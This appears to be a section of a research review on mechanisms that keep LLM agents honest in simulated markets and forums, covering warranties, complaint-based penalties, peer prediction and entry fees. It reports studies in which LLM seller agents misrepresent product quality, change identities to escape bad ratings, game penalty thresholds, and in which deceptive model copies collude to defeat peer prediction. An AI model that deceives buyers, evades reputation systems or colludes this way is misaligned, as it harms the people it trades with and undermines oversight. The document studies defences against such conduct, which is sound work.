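*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests a voluntary bond in a simulated shop called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Only the seller knew whether a product was high or low quality, and the advertised quality set the price. In one version, only ratings protected buyers. In the other, sellers could also deposit 8 to attach a warranty to a product advertised as high quality. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the warranty and received the deposit if the claim was false.

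| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality advertised as high | 6 | −4 |
| The same, after a successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

If buyers challenge a false warranty with probability *p*, the seller earns 6 − 8*p* on average. This is less than the 4 it would earn by being honest when *p* is above a quarter.

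The researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about five ways to exploit ratings. Besides cheating in the first and last rounds, sellers chose to escape a bad record with a new identity in 63% of their answers, to cut prices to build up a rating quickly in 23%, and to cheat before new ratings became visible in 16%. The questions were leading; one told sellers they had already collected many bad reviews through fraud. But sellers also acted on such plans, changing identity about 11 times per run.

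Warranties reduced false sales by more than two-thirds. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Result per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality products sold honestly | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95 | 83 |
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

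Lost deposits can't explain this improvement. The 14 false sales earned sellers 84, the full 6 each, so the reported profits include no forfeited deposits. Buyers also bought everything on offer in both versions, including products without a warranty, so a seller could have kept lying and left the warranty off. With a budget of 18 per round, it would have earned 54 from nine false products, compared with 16 from four honest high-quality ones. GPT-4o apparently became more honest because of how it responded to the rules, even though lying was still more profitable.

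A more calculating agent might not respond this way, so the operator also needs readers to discount claims without a warranty. The paper shows that honesty is then an equilibrium. Truthful sellers always attach the warranty because they get their deposit back, while liars either attach it and lose the deposit or leave it off and find no buyers.

The researchers also sent the sellers alarming messages and let them write to each other. With warranties, false sales fell to 0 when the message was about higher platform fees and to 1 when it was about a debt. False sales stayed at 8 when the message was about a price war, close to the 9.8 with ratings alone. The researchers suggest that a price war leaves honest sellers with thinner margins, but the simulation fixed all prices, so the message didn't change anyone's margin.

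Sellers in this market always know the quality of their products, whereas a poster can be wrong about S. The paper cites experiments that are closer to a forum, in which people who could attach a warranty to what they shared passed on more true and less false information.

### A penalty based on complaints

A warranty works only if someone can establish the truth afterwards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that can't do this and see only how many buyers complain. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. If *r* is a seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and *D* is its complaint rate, the platform lowers the reputation by

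$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

Here τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, *c* sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good reputation. Buyers examine trusted sellers' claims less closely, so each complaint about such a seller probably reflects more lies. Reputation also recovers a little every round, and a lower reputation reduces sales.

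In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 5% of its buyers therefore loses nothing. If 17.5% complain, a seller with a reputation of 0.9 loses 0.42*c*, and one with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.17*c*.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule in markets of 30 LLM merchants selling products from real catalogues. The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best current models. Telling the merchants to be honest hardly helped. When the prompt also pushed them to beat their rivals, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false.

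With all four models, the new penalty gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 89% to 96% under the other penalties, which included a version of the beta reputation score. The difference came from the forgiven complaints. When none were forgiven, honest sellers lost 11% of their sales under the same rule.

But the penalty hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the program added a note to their prompt after their reputation had fallen, saying that their last change was hurting them and that they should reverse it. When a version of the note stayed in the prompt, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A neutral note added at the same moments had no effect. When the prompt explained the penalty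 every round, about half the claims were still false.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But the note also contained instructions, so the experiment doesn't fully separate self-interest from obedience. The operator of an open forum can send such a note, but each agent's owner decides whether it reaches the agent's prompt.

The forgiven margin leaves room for some lies. In theory, a perfectly calculating seller could mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty, or 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. LLM merchants that tried to stay just below the limit lied far too often and lost their reputations, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

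On a competitive forum, the poster's rivals would be the ones complaining, but the experiments included no false complaints from competitors and no colluding merchants. The platform also estimates the normal complaint rate from its least-criticised sellers, which works only if enough of them are honest. A forum could reduce false complaints by also requiring a bond for each complaint.

### One liar with many names

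A reputation penalty does little to deter a liar who can open a new account. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One liar controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each seller. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the liar's sellers fell below 0.3, the liar replaced that seller with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

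Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 avoided most of the bad offers. The liar earned less than 5% of the market's revenue when it used three names and 10% to 17% when it used nine. But buyers also became more cautious about everyone, and their bids fell from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers lost sales because of the liar.

Karten and colleagues tried two remedies for buyers. The first was a prompt that listed normal prices for each quality level, warned that some sellers lie, and told buyers to compare description, price and reputation. When the liar used six false names, the prompt cut its share of revenue by about 30% while trading stayed at a similar level. The prompt also gave buyers useful price information, so the warning alone might have had a smaller effect.

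The second remedy was to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. The share of false sellers it detected rose only from 88% to 92%, although the number of false names also increased during training. Neither remedy removed the liar's main advantage, the starting reputation of 0.8. An operator could lower the starting reputation, but that would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

### Paying reports for what they predict

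Sometimes the operator can neither check a claim nor count on honest complaints. For such cases, *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which compares reports with each other. The method doesn't pay posters simply for agreeing, because that would punish anyone with an unusual experience.

Their example has two kinds of product and two possible signals. Here, the products are suppliers and the signals are on-time or late deliveries. Supplier S is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable supplier makes 85% of its deliveries on time, and an unreliable one makes 45%. Two kiosks each get a delivery from S and report whether it was on time.

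If the first kiosk's delivery was late, S is more likely to be unreliable, but there is still a 54% chance that the second kiosk's delivery was on time. A kiosk paid for agreement would therefore falsely report "on time". With peer prediction, the forum uses the first report to calculate the probability of each possible second report. It then pays the first kiosk the logarithm of the probability calculated for the second kiosk's actual report. The table shows the payments to a kiosk whose delivery was late.

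| First kiosk reports | Forum's probability of a second report of "on time" | Payment if the second report is "on time" | Payment if it is "late" | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late (true) | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| On time (false) | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Posters earn more by reporting truthfully because truthful reports give the forum the most accurate prediction. Adding the same amount to every payment makes all payments positive and still leaves truthful reports paying more. The forum can then pay posters enough to make reporting worthwhile, so that they don't stay silent.

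But the advantage of honesty is small. Miller and colleagues point out that an operator can multiply the payments until they outweigh a poster's conflict of interest. Outweighing a lie worth 200 would take a multiplier of about 3,000. The best and worst payments would then differ by about 2,700, and an honest kiosk could lose that much by bad luck.

### When reports agree for the wrong reason

Honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, meaning no kiosk gains by lying if the others are honest. But kiosks can do better by lying together. If both always report "on time", each scores −0.34 every time, while honest kiosks average −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second report at random after everyone has posted, looking for suspicious patterns, and hiring an outside expert in doubtful cases. Choosing at random helps little if one owner writes most of the reports.

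*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested a related method on LLMs. A separate model predicted one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's answer, and the second participant earned points if its answer improved the prediction. When the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and the predictor was Mistral 7B, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better than the honest ones. With a much smaller predictor, the honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

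The method also worked better for some subjects than for others. The correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. A claim about S is more like general knowledge than mathematics, because nobody can derive it by reasoning.

Agents built on the same model can unintentionally defeat the method. If two kiosks misread a supplier's notice in the same way, each report predicts the other well, so the forum rewards the mistake. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten honest agents on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

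Using different companies' models may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. As with repeated posts, the problem is smaller when each kiosk reports on its own delivery.

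An operator that can check some claims probably doesn't need peer prediction. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared peer prediction with a simpler rule that checks a random share of reports against a trusted evaluation and pays for the rest unconditionally. They proved that the simpler rule gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction methods, with fewer trusted evaluations. On the kiosk forum, the operator could ask S about a random selection of posts.

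### Choosing between the rules

The next table compares these rules with four others an operator could use.

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Effect on useful posts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond or warranty | Posters, including honest ones who make mistakes | More checking, but fewer uncertain warnings | Theory, LLM agents and people |
| Penalty based on complaints | Posters with many complaints, and the readers they mislead first | Little harm if the complaints are honest | LLM agents |
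| Peer prediction | The operator, or other posters if they fund the payments | Pays for reports that nobody can check | Theory, and LLMs answering test questions |
| Identity cost | Newcomers | Shuts out posters with little money or only one thing to report | Theory; LLM agents only for the harm from free names |
| Disclosure of positions | Posters, whose rivals learn their plans | Makes posts easier to judge, but some posters fall silent | Theory, and indirect tests of LLM readers |
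| Warning labels | The operator, and honest posters it labels wrongly | Readers may reject true posts | LLM agents, with mixed results |
| Market price instead of posts | Whoever loses the trades, often the operator | Pays for information but leaves out the reasons | Theory and LLM agents |

Charging a fee to open an account deters lying much like a bond does. Suppose the operator closes an account as soon as it catches a lie. At a detection rate of 0.4, a liar tells 2.5 lies per account on average and earns 500, so the fee has to be more than 500 to make lying unprofitable. Honest posters get a bond back, but not an entry fee. A fee of 500 comes to 0.50 per post for a member that writes 1,000 posts, but a newcomer with only one warning to post has to pay the full amount for it. A bond on each post also makes changing names pointless, because the liar has already paid the bond before it can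 leave.

Readers don't have to guess a poster's motive if it is disclosed. An exchange can automatically attach a trader's holdings to its posts, so the trader can't misstate them. The mood-manipulating trader in Byrd's simulation would have been easier to recognise if each enthusiastic post had shown that the trader was about to sell. The disclosure should be short and next to the post, because Wu and colleagues' models hardly took motives into account in long transcripts. But an honest kiosk may not want competitors to see its stock, and might stop posting. To avoid this, the operator could show only whether the poster sells to the same customers or does business with S.

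Deciding which posts deserve a label takes more work than displaying one. In the fraud benchmark by Ren, Zheng and colleagues, labels on malicious posts had at most a small effect, even though the researchers knew which posts were malicious. A general warning on every post would be easier but, like Robinson and colleagues' warning prompt, it could make readers miss good advice. An operator that is sure a post is false would do better to remove it or attach the correction.

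Readers can use a market price instead of posts for questions that will later have a clear answer. Suppose the forum offers shares that pay 1 if S fails this week. A rival that knows S has failed could buy 70 of them at an average price of 0.10 and earn 63, slightly more than the 60 it loses when the reader learns of the failure from the rising price. With a trade, unlike a forum post, the rival profits from revealing the truth and loses money if it is wrong. The 63 comes from other traders, or from the operator if it has to subsidise the market to attract them.

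Removing public comments might do little harm, since they didn't make prices detectably more accurate in Galanis's markets. Many of those prices were far from the truth, though. A market can't create independent knowledge. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a market of ten honest agents on one model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. The kiosk agent also can't learn from a price of 0.60 whether S has gone bankrupt or only lost a truck, which it needs to know before it chooses another supplier.
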